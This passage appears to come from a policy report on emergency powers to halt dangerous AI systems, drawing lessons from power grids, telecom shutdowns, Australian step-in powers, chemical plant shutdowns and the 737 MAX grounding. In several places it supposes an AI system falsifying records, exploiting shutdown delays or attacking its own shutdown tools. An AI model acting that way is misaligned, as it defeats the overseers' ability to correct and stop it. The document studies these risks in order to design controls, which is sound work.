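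*AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, from E&E News, reports that an industry coalition had previously claimed better communication had "greatly reduced" such events in Virginia. The July event suggests that communication alone is not enough. PJM is now considering ride-through standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. Behr (2026) reports in *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* that NERC began drafting its own standards for large computing sites in March 2026 and hoped to approve them by the end of the year. Savalia (2026) argues in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that NERC's investigation of the 2024 event had already shown why such rules were needed.

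The data centres, the solar installations in Spain and the Texas generators with nine-minute timers all had good reason to protect their equipment. The danger came from many devices reacting to the same disturbance in the same way. AI customers could create a similar problem if they all set their programs to switch to the same second provider when the first fails, because the sudden extra demand might take down the second provider too.

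An order to stop a large AI system can also disturb the grid, even if the power stays connected, because idle processors use far less electricity. Suddenly halting 1.5 GW of computing would have the same initial effect as disconnecting it. If the operator of the invented grid's data centres shut them down in five steps of 300 MW, the grid's frequency would initially change by only 0.025 Hz per second after each step, and generators would have time to adjust in between. An emergency authority should therefore warn the grid operator before it halts a very large site, and halt the site in steps if the danger allows the delay.

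### Making data centres give way in a shortage

Officials are also deciding whether data centres should lose grid power before households do. A Texas law of June 2025 directs regulators to write standards requiring large power users, including data centres, to disconnect during grid emergencies (Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*). The requirement is meant to protect the grid, and it applies to data centres regardless of what their computers are doing.

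The federal government took a similar approach when Winter Storm Fern struck in January 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised PJM, ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centres and other large users to run on their backup generators. He said such generators could produce 35 GW (Luke and Harrison, 2026, *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*). These generators generally power only their own sites, so they help households by freeing up grid power. The measure could not help people whose local lines were down, including many in Nashville.

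Between May and late July, the department issued six more authorisations of this kind for PJM and SPP, some of them extensions of earlier ones. They allow a grid operator to move data centres to backup power but don't move them automatically. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that PJM and SPP both said they had not used the authorisations. PJM came close in early July, when it warned large users that they might have to switch within 15 minutes. The authorisations are therefore largely untested, and the involuntary switch of 22 July shows that moving many sites at once can itself cause problems.

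PJM says that without a federal order it lacks the authority to curtail data centres and needs others to cooperate. It has proposed that utilities reduce data centres' demand before any households are disconnected, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. In a separate paper, PJM suggested cutting off new large users first if they had not brought their own power supply (The Western Journal's *Nation's Largest Grid Operator Warns Drastic Measures Required*). In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a partisan magazine.

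Putting all data centres in one priority tier ignores the differences in what they do. Luke and Harrison point out that some hold medical records, bank accounts and airline reservations, while others run work that can wait. Many operators ask utilities for power that is available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. But in August 2025 Google agreed with two utilities to move non-urgent AI work away from times when the grid is under strain. This lets the company reduce its power use without interrupting everything in a data centre.

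The grid operator usually can't make that distinction itself. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that operators lack reliable ways to see and control what large users do. Legal scholarship also hasn't settled which customers should have priority. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (2025) asks whether considerations such as national security and jobs should affect a customer's priority, which no one can decide from the physics of the grid.

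### Could US law disconnect an AI facility?

All these powers are meant for electricity shortages. Officials would need a different legal basis to cut power to a data centre running a dangerous AI system while the grid had plenty of electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Heatmap News explains that grid law wasn't written for a computing site that urgently threatens people thousands of miles away. Two federal provisions come closest to authorising such a cutoff.

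The orders on backup generators rely on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity during a war or an emergency. The emergencies it lists include sudden increases in demand, shortages and "other causes". A government lawyer could argue that a dangerous AI system is one of those other causes, and that an order to stop delivering power to a building is an order about delivery.

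That argument is weak. The Energy Department's rule defines an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which an AI system does not create merely by being dangerous. The federal appeals court in Washington has also read section 202(c) narrowly. It described the section as a last resort for immediate threats to the grid when it struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement (Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026)). Regulators had already found that the plant was not needed, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. The backup-generator orders are a poor precedent for stopping AI because they are supposed to leave the data centres running.

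The department had issued more than 40 such orders and extensions between May 2025 and the ruling. The June export order against Anthropic also stretched an older law for a new purpose, and the government rescinded it before any court could rule. Courts can correct an unlawful order, but their rulings may come too late to help the people who had to obey it.

Section 215A, which Congress added to the act in 2015, deals with attacks on the grid. Once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order measures to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure, without notice or a hearing. The secretary can give these orders to the owners, operators and users of the infrastructure at risk. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. Qualifying emergencies include a malicious electronic attack on the grid's control systems,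 or imminent danger of one.

Sections 215A and 202(c) are most useful when an AI system threatens the electricity supply itself. If an AI agent were attacking a utility's control systems, section 215A might justify ordering a power company to disconnect the data centre running it. Lawyers could still dispute whether an attack is "malicious" if no human intended it, and whether disconnection is necessary to protect the grid. If the agent were stealing from hospitals and leaving the grid alone, section 215A would not apply. Section 202(c) would become relevant if an attack had already caused an electricity shortage.

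In a catastrophe, officials might act first and deal with the law later. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this, so they concentrate on a moderately dangerous system at a known site. In such a case, a utility's lawyers would probably want to know which law required the company to cut off a paying customer. A court order would settle the question, but it might come too late.

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite case. It mainly argues that electricity controls would fail for partly different reasons from controls on software or chips, so they could add some protection even if imperfect. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts also needs land, cooling and permits, and cannot easily move. This is a good argument for controlling the construction and supply of the largest sites. It is less persuasive for emergencies,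 because backup generators can keep a site running through a power cut and a copied model may need only a small site.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The grid's emergency system relies on frequency, which every operator and relay can measure. Everyone agrees what a normal reading is, and changes in frequency show within seconds whether a response is working. On the night of 15 February 2021, ERCOT's staff could tell from the frequency, without debate, that the Texas grid was in danger and that their first power cuts had been too small.

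AI danger has no such signal. An agent's hidden actions, a jailbreak and stolen model weights leave different evidence, often held by different companies, and experts may disagree about what it means. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 led officials to withdraw the model, although outside specialists thought it posed little extra risk. Colgan and colleagues list disagreement over whether a system is out of control as one reason earlier attempts to stop it might fail. Unlike an electricity shortage, a dangerous AI system might also falsify the records that people use to judge it.

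Developers can still set thresholds for particular events, such as an agent using a credential that nobody gave it. A program could then suspend the agent's account automatically, much as a relay disconnects a circuit. However, the use of such a credential could have an innocent explanation, so it is weaker evidence than a relay's direct measurement of what it protects. Automatic measures for AI should therefore begin with small, reversible steps, and people should decide whether to shut down a whole model unless the evidence is very strong.

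Load shedding also works because it matters little which customers lose power. If ERCOT needs to shed 1,000 MW, it can cut off customers in Dallas or Houston with much the same effect on frequency. In a stop emergency, an AI authority would have to find the dangerous program, because stopping a thousand harmless ones does nothing about it. It could not order each company to shut down a share of its systems and expect the danger to fall by the same share.

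A shortage of compute is much closer to a shortage of electricity. A cloud operator can measure how busy its processors are and how long requests wait, and cutting off any large enough user frees capacity for others on the same machines. The operator could publish alert levels based on those measurements and sign up customers who agree to pause their work first. The comparison is still imperfect, because no single measurement shows the balance of supply and demand across the whole AI industry, as frequency does for a grid. One provider may have idle processors while another turns customers away, and software written for one provider's machines may not run on the other's. A central authority would have to collect and compare figures from different providers.

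Restoring service also differs. After a blackout, operators can reconnect customers as soon as the grid is stable, since the customers did nothing wrong. A shortage of compute can end the same way. But when an authority has stopped a dangerous AI system, working processors and a steady power supply do not justify restarting it. Somebody has to show that the original fault is gone, and grid operators have no tool for doing that.

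## What do telecommunications teach about priority access and ordered shutdowns?

Section 706 of the US Communications Act lets the president give vital messages priority in wartime, and also close the networks that carry them. The United States has since built separate arrangements for each. The priority schemes operate every day under published rules, while the procedure for shutting down mobile networks is largely secret. Other governments have often used shutdowns against protesters.

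### How priority users get through

Three American schemes keep important users connected.

| Scheme | What it speeds up | How a user invokes it | Whether companies must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) | Installing and repairing circuits | A code attached to the circuit, for repairs before anything breaks | Yes, for ordinary telephone carriers |
| Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) | Calls on the public telephone network | The caller dials an access number and enters a PIN | Only under contracts with the government |
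| Wireless Priority Service (WPS) | Mobile calls | The caller dials a short code before each call | No, but companies that offer it must follow federal rules |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director would handle emergency orders under H.R. 9917, runs all three. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules for TSP and WPS. In 2022, TSP covered about 365,000 circuits for more than 2,000 organisations, and WPS had more than 606,000 users, according to the FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022).

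To enrol a circuit in TSP, an organisation must certify that it supports a national security or emergency function. A hospital or a city government also needs a federal agency to sponsor its request. CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Service Vendor Guide* (2025) explains that the organisation then receives a 12-character code to give to its carrier. The carrier must pass the code on to its subcontractors so that their repair crews know the circuit's priority level.

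Restoration ranks run from 1, the highest, to 5. New circuits have the same five ranks plus a higher one, E, for emergencies. Suppose a flood wrecks an exchange. An air-defence line has restoration rank 1, a relief agency needs a new line ranked E, a hospital's line has restoration rank 3, and a law firm's line has no rank. The carrier restores the air-defence line first, then installs the relief agency's line, then repairs the hospital's line and finally the law firm's.

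Before any of these, the carrier repairs the circuits it owns and needs to control and repair its network. Texas lacked an effective rule of this kind in 2021, when utilities cut power to the gas facilities that supplied their own power stations.

When the network is congested, GETS and WPS move priority calls ahead of ordinary ones. WPS ranks its users in five tiers, with the president and other senior leaders at the top, followed by disaster response and military command, public health and policing, utilities and public welfare, and disaster recovery. Das (2022) notes that the revised rules expressly allow WPS to pre-empt public communications, so a priority call may displace someone else's.

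Communications law forbids carriers to give any customer unreasonable preference. The FCC wrote the WPS rules partly because a carrier that put emergency staff first might otherwise have broken that law.

Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) applies without a declared emergency, whether a digger cuts a cable or a hurricane strikes (CISA (2023)), which gives carriers regular practice. But an organisation has to request restoration priority before its circuit fails, and CISA has allowed itself up to 30 days to assign priority codes. Users may also have to pay set-up and monthly charges. A small clinic that didn't know about the scheme, or couldn't afford it, would have no priority during a flood, however much its patients needed the line.

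### When the whole network fails

Priority access is of little use if the network's core has failed. Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost its mobile, internet and home telephone services for about a day, starting early on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost service.

The outage began when staff mistakenly removed a filter during an upgrade. The filter had limited the routing information reaching the core of the network, and without it the core routers were overloaded. Mobile and fixed-line services shared that core, so both went down. Engineers also needed the core network to access the equipment, and many had Rogers phones, which made it hard to reach colleagues. A cloud operator's engineers could lose access to its equipment in the same way.

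Many people could not call 911. A mobile phone can normally use another company's network for an emergency call when it cannot detect its own. But Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed attached to a network that could not complete their calls. Debit payments and electronic transfers through Interac, the national payment network, also failed across the country, even for people who were not Rogers customers, because Interac relied on Rogers.

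Rival companies offered to help, but Rogers said it could not move its customers to their networks because the user records it needed were inaccessible behind its failed core network. An AI service could have the same weakness. A second provider with idle processors would be a poor fallback for a hospital if the first provider held all the hospital's instructions, stored documents and login system.

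After the Rogers outage in July 2022, Canada's industry minister gave the main carriers 60 days to agree on how to help one another. In September they signed an agreement covering emergency roaming, mutual assistance, and warnings to the public and to governments. Rogers also decided to separate its mobile and fixed-line cores, which addresses the cause of the outage more directly. Emergency roaming would have done little in July because Rogers could not transfer its customers to other networks.

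### American powers to cut communications

The shutdown powers in section 706 are broader for radio than for wires. The president may close radio stations, or put them under government control, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. The president may close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and it lapses no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Neither power requires a judge's prior approval.

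Congress wrote these clauses long before the internet, and it is unsettled how far they apply to it. Cutting a data centre's fibre links, the fifth rung of the ladder that Colgan and colleagues describe, would most naturally fall under the wire clause. To use that clause, the government would have to argue that an AI agent stealing from hospitals amounted to a threat of war.

Officials have a separate procedure for mobile networks, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, American authorities feared that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb, and they cut mobile service in tunnels in New York with little coordination. A committee of industry executives that advised the president on telecommunications then helped create a common process, which the government adopted in 2006.

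Under SOP 303, state homeland security officials or the federal Department of Homeland Security can request a shutdown in one place, such as a tunnel, or across a whole city. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine, asks questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers. It follows a similar process to restore service. This outline comes from the committee's review for 2006–2007. The complaint in EPIC's *Joint Appendix* (2014) notes that the details remained unpublished.

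In August 2011 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, which runs trains around San Francisco, turned off mobile service in some of its stations for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest against a police shooting. It used its own equipment and did not need SOP 303. Passengers who had no part in the protest could not call for help by mobile phone from those platforms.

### The lawsuit over secret criteria

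The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for SOP 303 in July 2012. It wanted to know, among other things, what criteria officials used to decide on a shutdown. The department released a heavily redacted copy, and EPIC sued in February 2013.

The department argued that publishing the procedure could endanger lives, because bombers might learn how to defeat it. It relied on an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger "any individual". Boasberg (2013), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, ruled for EPIC, holding that the department had to identify the people at risk with some specificity.

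The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling on 10 February 2015. It held that preventing bombings was a law-enforcement purpose (Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015)) and that the Department of Homeland Security did not have to say which individuals publication would endanger. The department could therefore withhold "much, if not all" of the document. EPIC asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision created a form of secrecy far broader than the classification system. The full court declined, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2016.

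The department's fear was reasonable for some of the contents. Someone who knew how the coordinating centre verified a caller might be able to fake a shutdown order or block a real one. It is less clear why a bomber would gain much from knowing how serious a threat must be before officials cut service. An AI authority could keep its authentication codes secret while publishing the grounds for a stop order. Without published grounds, outsiders have no standard for judging a shutdown. Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic had the same problem.

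### Egypt's five days offline

Egypt's shutdown in January 2011 is the best-known example of a government disconnecting a whole country. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, three days into mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the main internet providers withdrew the routing information that other networks used to reach them. About nine-tenths of the country's networks became unreachable within about an hour. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Mobile calls also stopped for about a day.

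Internet service returned on 2 February. The OECD estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at $90 million or more, about $18 million a day for five days. The full cost was higher, because the estimate covered lost telecommunications and internet revenue but not losses in sectors such as tourism and online retail.

The Egyptian government shut down service by giving orders to a handful of companies, without having to reach every user's device or control the cables itself. Vodafone said that Egyptian law entitled the government to give these orders. The legal basis did not limit the shutdown. The shutdown failed politically, since the protests continued and Mubarak resigned nine days after service came back.

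### Counting shutdowns

The most widely used count of internet shutdowns comes from Access Now, a digital-rights group, and its partners. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together just over half of the total. Armed conflict triggered 125 shutdowns, protests and political instability 64, elections 12, and attempts to stop cheating in school exams 11. These categories can overlap, and half of the election shutdowns also involved protests.

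Access Now defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place. The definition covers slowing connections and blocking platforms where people exchange messages, but not blocking news sites. The disruption must last more than an hour, and researchers must be able to attribute it to someone.

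The count measures decisions more than hours of lost service. Several disruptions that follow from one decision count as one shutdown. Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 covered 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 limited to the Kurdistan region. A block that lasts for years counts once each year, the same as a two-hour cut. The count also understates shutdowns in countries that hide them. Access Now says it could document so many in India partly because courts had required officials to publish their orders, while it probably missed hundreds of local shutdowns in Myanmar in earlier years.

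In the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), India has by far the most shutdowns, but China has the most days of shutdown because of one very long case. According to the same analysis, researchers find it increasingly hard to tell deliberate cuts from accidental failures. Official summaries can also confuse the figures. UN Geneva (2026) gives at least 300 incidents for the past two years combined, about as many as Access Now counted in 2024 alone.

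### Safety reasons and political use

No dataset shows how often officials sincerely believe the safety reasons they give for shutdowns. The closest available test is shutdowns during protests and political instability. Outside India, where the law requires publication, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of these shutdowns in 2025 and gave the public no reason for the rest. When they did acknowledge a shutdown, they cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties.

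Rosson and Anthonio call these reasons excuses. They write for a campaign that considers every shutdown unacceptable, so their claim deserves some caution, but the timing of many cases supports it. Belarus blocked or slowed several platforms the day before its presidential election in January 2025 and lifted the restrictions once officials declared the incumbent the winner. After protests in June 2025, Togo's authorities slowed the internet from 9 am to midnight every day for more than two months.

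A real danger in some places can also lead to shutdowns in places that do not face it. Russian officials justified a wave of mobile internet cuts in 2025 as protection against Ukrainian drones. The Insider, a Russian news outlet that Rosson and Anthonio cite, found that 26 of the regions affected in May and June had had no drone attacks.

Thailand had a more convincing reason when it cut electricity, telephone lines and internet service to places across its border with Myanmar, where criminal groups ran online fraud centres. The centres switched to generators and satellite internet, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. The cuts hurt residents more than the centres. A power cut aimed at a dangerous AI system could likewise harm bystanders more than the system.

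Shutdowns can also make other emergencies worse. Restrictions already in place in Myanmar hampered rescue work after an earthquake killed more than 2,000 people in March 2025. In Russia, mobile internet cuts prevented parents from remotely monitoring the glucose levels of children with diabetes. The officials who ordered these measures probably did not consider these effects.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

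Withdrawing one AI model is a much narrower measure than disconnecting a country. When Fable 5 went offline, its users could still call an ambulance, read the news and use other models, including Anthropic's own. Withdrawing a model is closer to blocking a single platform. In January 2025, TikTok went offline in the United States for 14 hours under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. Rosson and Anthonio count this as the country's first shutdown.

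Both kinds of order still affect everyone who shares the service. The Central African Republic gets internet access through cables that land in Cameroon. When Cameroon's connection failed in October 2025, during protests over an election, the Central African Republic also lost service for much of the same day. Rosson and Anthonio infer that someone had tampered with the cable, though the operators blamed a fault at the landing station.

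Governments may also act more often when they can use narrower measures, because these provoke less opposition. Platform blocks rose from 58 in 2023 to 94 in 2025, an increase of 62%, while total shutdowns rose by only 8%. Part of the increase in blocks may come from better records, since Access Now has been working to add blocks it had previously missed. But even a narrow block can provoke a crisis. Nepal's ban on 26 social media platforms in September 2025 set off mass protests, in which security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people.

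Shutdowns and AI stop orders also differ in their purpose. Most political shutdowns aim to stop people talking to one another, whereas halting a purchasing agent that has begun placing unauthorised orders would not stop anyone communicating. Stopping a chatbot is more like a political shutdown, because many people use chatbots to find information and a government may dislike the answers. The shutdown figures cannot be used to estimate how often an American or European authority would misuse an AI power, because they come mainly from countries at war or with weak courts and leave out emergencies in which officials could have cut service but chose not to. They do show that governments can easily cite "national security" as a reason and that outsiders have difficulty checking it.

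### Do published rules and courts reduce abuse?

Supporters of a stop power can reply that these abuses call for better rules, with published criteria, time limits and court review, all of which India has tried.

In August 2019 the Indian government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir as it removed the region's special constitutional status. The Supreme Court ruled on the shutdown in January 2020, in a case brought by the newspaper editor Anuradha Bhasin. It held that officials may not suspend the internet indefinitely, that any suspension must be necessary, proportionate and regularly reviewed, and that officials must publish their orders so that people can challenge them. But the court did not order full service restored, and high-speed mobile internet did not return across the region until February 2021.

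Shutdowns did not fall quickly after the ruling. Access Now's annual reports counted 109 in India in 2020 and 116 in 2023. The count fell to 65 in 2025, the lowest since 2017, which might reflect the court's requirements, calmer politics or the growing cost of disconnecting an economy that relies on mobile payments. Publication also makes the years harder to compare, because it reveals shutdowns that researchers would otherwise have missed.

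In late 2020, India's government also capped each suspension order at 15 days, but officials could issue a new order when the old one ran out. During ethnic violence in Manipur in 2023, the state government kept mobile internet off for most of seven months by renewing short orders. The cap meant officials had to decide again at least every 15 days, but it didn't require them to give stronger reasons each time.

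Courts elsewhere have usually ruled after the shutdowns had ended. In 2020 the regional court of the Economic Community of West African States found that Togo had acted unlawfully by cutting the internet during protests in 2017. Togo still slowed the internet for weeks during protests in 2025. The court also ruled against Senegal in 2025 over shutdowns in 2023. Such judgments give victims a remedy and set a precedent for future cases, but Togo's conduct suggests that a regional court's ruling is a weak deterrent.

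The evidence that safeguards prevent abuse is therefore thin. The evidence that they expose it is better, since published orders are one reason researchers know so much more about India than about Myanmar. Exposure can matter where voters and judges are able to act on it. In Bangladesh, after sustained demands for accountability, the authorities proposed a law that would ban all internet shutdowns. A total ban removes the need to judge each case, but an equivalent ban on AI shutdowns would leave nobody able to stop a dangerous system.

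After the Bay Area shutdown, California passed a law that since 2013 has generally required officials to get a court order before interrupting communications service. In an extreme emergency they may act first, but they must apply to a judge within hours, and the interruption may last only as long as the danger requires. A judge can therefore review a wrongful shutdown in time to shorten it, whereas the rulings on Togo and Senegal came too late to do so. It is hard to tell whether the law has deterred wrongful shutdowns, because one transit agency's three-hour cut in 2011 is too small a baseline for measuring a change.

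## What do step-in powers, plant shutdowns and aircraft groundings add?

In the grid and telephone examples, companies mostly carried out emergency orders on their own equipment. Australia has also prepared for a company that can't or won't act. Under the step-in power in Part 3A of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, officials can question an owner or operator of critical infrastructure, then give it orders, and as a last resort have a government agency work on its computers.

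### Australia's step-in powers

CISC's *Government Assistance*, a guide from the agency that administers the act, lists the conditions for using Part 3A. An incident must have affected, be affecting or be about to affect a critical asset. There must be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. There must also be no other regulatory system that offers a practical and effective response. The home affairs minister can then authorise the department's secretary, its most senior civil servant, to use three powers.

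| Power | What the secretary may do | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | Require a company to provide specific information about the incident | Officials need the information to decide whether to use another power |
| Action direction | Order the company to do something | The minister has consulted the company and found it unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. The order is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
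| Intervention request | Ask a government agency to act on the company's computers | The conditions for an action direction apply, but the minister must also find that such a direction would not be practical or effective. The incident is a cyber security incident, and the prime minister and defence minister agree |

Suppose an AI agent schedules the pumps for an Australian water company and starts running them dry. Officials would first ask which pumps it controls and which towns depend on them. If the company had already disconnected the agent, they could take no further action. If the company refused to disconnect it for fear of losing its schedules, the secretary could order the company to switch to manual control. If the agent had locked staff out of the system, such an order might be useless. The government agency could then disconnect the agent directly, provided the lockout counted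 as a cyber security incident.

A company that obeys an action direction gets immunity from civil claims. Without that immunity, a water company might hesitate to reduce the supply to a factory that could sue for breach of contract.

Parliament provides most of the oversight. After using any of the three powers, the secretary must send a parliamentary committee a written report on the incident, according to the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers. The minister also reports to Parliament every year on how often the government used the powers, and an inspector-general oversees interventions. But companies cannot challenge their use under Australia's main statute on judicial review. H.R. 9917 would protect companies better in this respect because it would let them appeal to a federal court.

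CISC's guide gives no example of the powers in use, so they are better evidence of how to design a step-in power than of how well one works. The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026), which covered the whole act, drew on 50 public submissions, a survey and roundtables with more than 600 participants. It found that companies saw the act's penalties as a "cost of doing business", according to iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"*.

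In July 2026 the government proposed a rule that would be useful in an AI emergency, along with higher penalties. Lander & Rogers' *SOCI Act 2026 reforms* (2026) explains that infrastructure companies would have to identify any supplier they depend on to keep a critical asset running, if that supplier can disable, restore or otherwise control it. They would give this information to CISC and arrange testing and incident response with the supplier. Officials would then know, before an emergency began, whom to call. A small hospital that could not get such terms from a large AI developer could avoid a breach by asking for them in writing, preparing a plan to reduce the risk, and disclosing the gap in its annual report.

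The comparison with AI is weakest where the company that a government can give orders to does not control the model. Australian officials could order the water company to disconnect its agent, but the model behind it might run in the United States. Officials would also struggle to repair a model. In June, Anthropic's staff trained the classifier that helped bring Fable 5 back, and an agency that had taken over the company's servers would probably have needed their help.

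### Why a chemical plant stops in sequence

Officials who take over a chemical plant can cause an accident by stopping it in the wrong way. Perez explains that a refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. An abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent.

In some reactors, the contents give off heat as they react. If operators cut all power at once, the cooling pumps stop but the reaction continues. The contents get hotter, which usually makes them react faster and give off still more heat. It is safer to stop the flow of ingredients first and keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down.

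Engineers design that sequence in advance and build in several layers of protection. An alarm first prompts the operator to act. If a reading still crosses a set threshold, an automatic system of sensors, controllers and valves takes the plant to a defined safe state. If that system also fails, relief valves and physical containment limit the damage.

The automatic system is commonly fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. For example, a valve on an ingredient pipe might need electricity to stay open, so that a spring closes it in a power cut. A valve for cooling water would instead need a spring that opens it.

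These protections still depend on a person recognising the danger or an instrument detecting it. In 2014 pressure alarms sounded at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes and did not realise that liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, was causing the pressure. The chemical escaped and killed four workers.

The person who notices a danger may lack the authority to stop the plant. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its engineers without waiting for a new law.

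### No agreed safe state for AI

A plant's designers can specify its safe state in temperatures, pressures and valve positions. There is no agreed equivalent for AI agents. Perez points out that even the EU AI Act's rule on stop buttons does not define "a safe state".

Suppose a charity's AI agent has withdrawn £50,000 from one account but not yet paid it into another. Stopping the agent immediately would leave the transfer half finished, but letting it finish would give a possibly dangerous system longer access to the charity's money. If an AI program warns nurses when a patient's condition worsens, switching it off could be the most dangerous option unless staff are ready to watch the patient themselves.

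The charity could follow its own shutdown sequence by blocking new tasks, completing or reversing the half-finished transfer, cancelling any scheduled payments, and then closing the agent's remaining accounts. Unlike a chemical reaction, a capable agent might exploit the minutes that an orderly shutdown takes, so a person or a separate program should cut off the agent's access before carrying out these steps. If the agent is doing serious harm, the charity may have to accept a disorderly shutdown and repair the damage later.

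A railway disaster in Canada shows that a system can also become dangerous after it has stopped. On 5 July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. Hand brakes and air brakes held it in place. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply them, the air brakes gradually lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The authorities responded with rules on securing parked trains.

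Stopping an AI system may likewise leave a vital service with nobody in charge. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent would not restart the plants. They would take days to return to full capacity, and the population would have no other source of drinking water. Stopping the agent would therefore require people ready to allocate electricity in its place and a plan for supplying water until the plants recover.

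### Triton and the shutdown system as a target

Attackers can target the systems used to stop a dangerous process. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports place in Saudi Arabia. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institution over the malware, though no court has ruled on who was responsible.

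The investigators found the Triton attack on the plant's safety system only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The safety controllers defaulted to a failed safe state, which automatically stopped the industrial process. If the controllers had failed without stopping the process, the plant might have kept running with nobody aware that its protection was unreliable.

However, if a system stops when its safety controls fail, anyone who can disrupt those controls can stop it. Attackers could also exploit the shutdown tools that H.R. 9917 and the British amendment would require. A criminal might disable them before misusing an AI system, or trigger them to cut off a hospital.

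Operators should therefore keep shutdown tools separate from the systems they stop, restrict who can change them, and test them regularly. Staff also need to find out quickly when a tool stops responding. An experimental agent could sensibly pause by default whenever it loses contact with its monitor. A medical service might instead switch to a fallback, so that a broken network cable does not leave patients without care.

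Triton is an imperfect precedent because the attack on the plant's controls did not come from the plant itself. A capable AI agent could be both the system that needs stopping and the attacker, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. Operators should therefore keep the passwords for its shutdown tools where it cannot read them.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have more experience than AI authorities of stopping the use of a product everywhere and later allowing it again. Boeing 737 MAX crashes at Lion Air in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people in total. Investigators traced much of the problem to software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a faulty reading.

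Regulators grounded the aircraft before they had that full explanation. China acted first, on 11 March, pointing out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The European regulator and several others followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March, citing evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking that showed similarities between the two flights.

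The FAA's order took effect immediately and covered American operators and all flights in US airspace. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing". Unlike an AI agent, an aircraft has an obvious safe state, parked on the ground, and the order gave each one time to reach it.

China acted on a suspicious pattern, while the FAA waited for physical evidence. No third 737 MAX crashed during those two days, so the FAA's delay did less harm than it might have. The FAA missed a more important chance to ground the aircraft after the first crash, when it ordered changes to the instructions for pilots and left the aircraft flying. The second crash followed four months later. A graduated response can fail this way if the first, mild measure doesn't deal with the fault. That doesn't prove that regulators should always ground a model after one crash, since many crashes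 have causes that other aircraft of the same type don't share.

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, about 20 months after imposing it. An airworthiness directive, a binding instruction on how to make an aircraft safe, specified the work that each aircraft needed "before further flight". Boeing changed the software, and pilots received new training. The European regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021. China had been among the first countries to ground it, and Chinese airlines were among the last to resume passenger flights with it, in January 2023.

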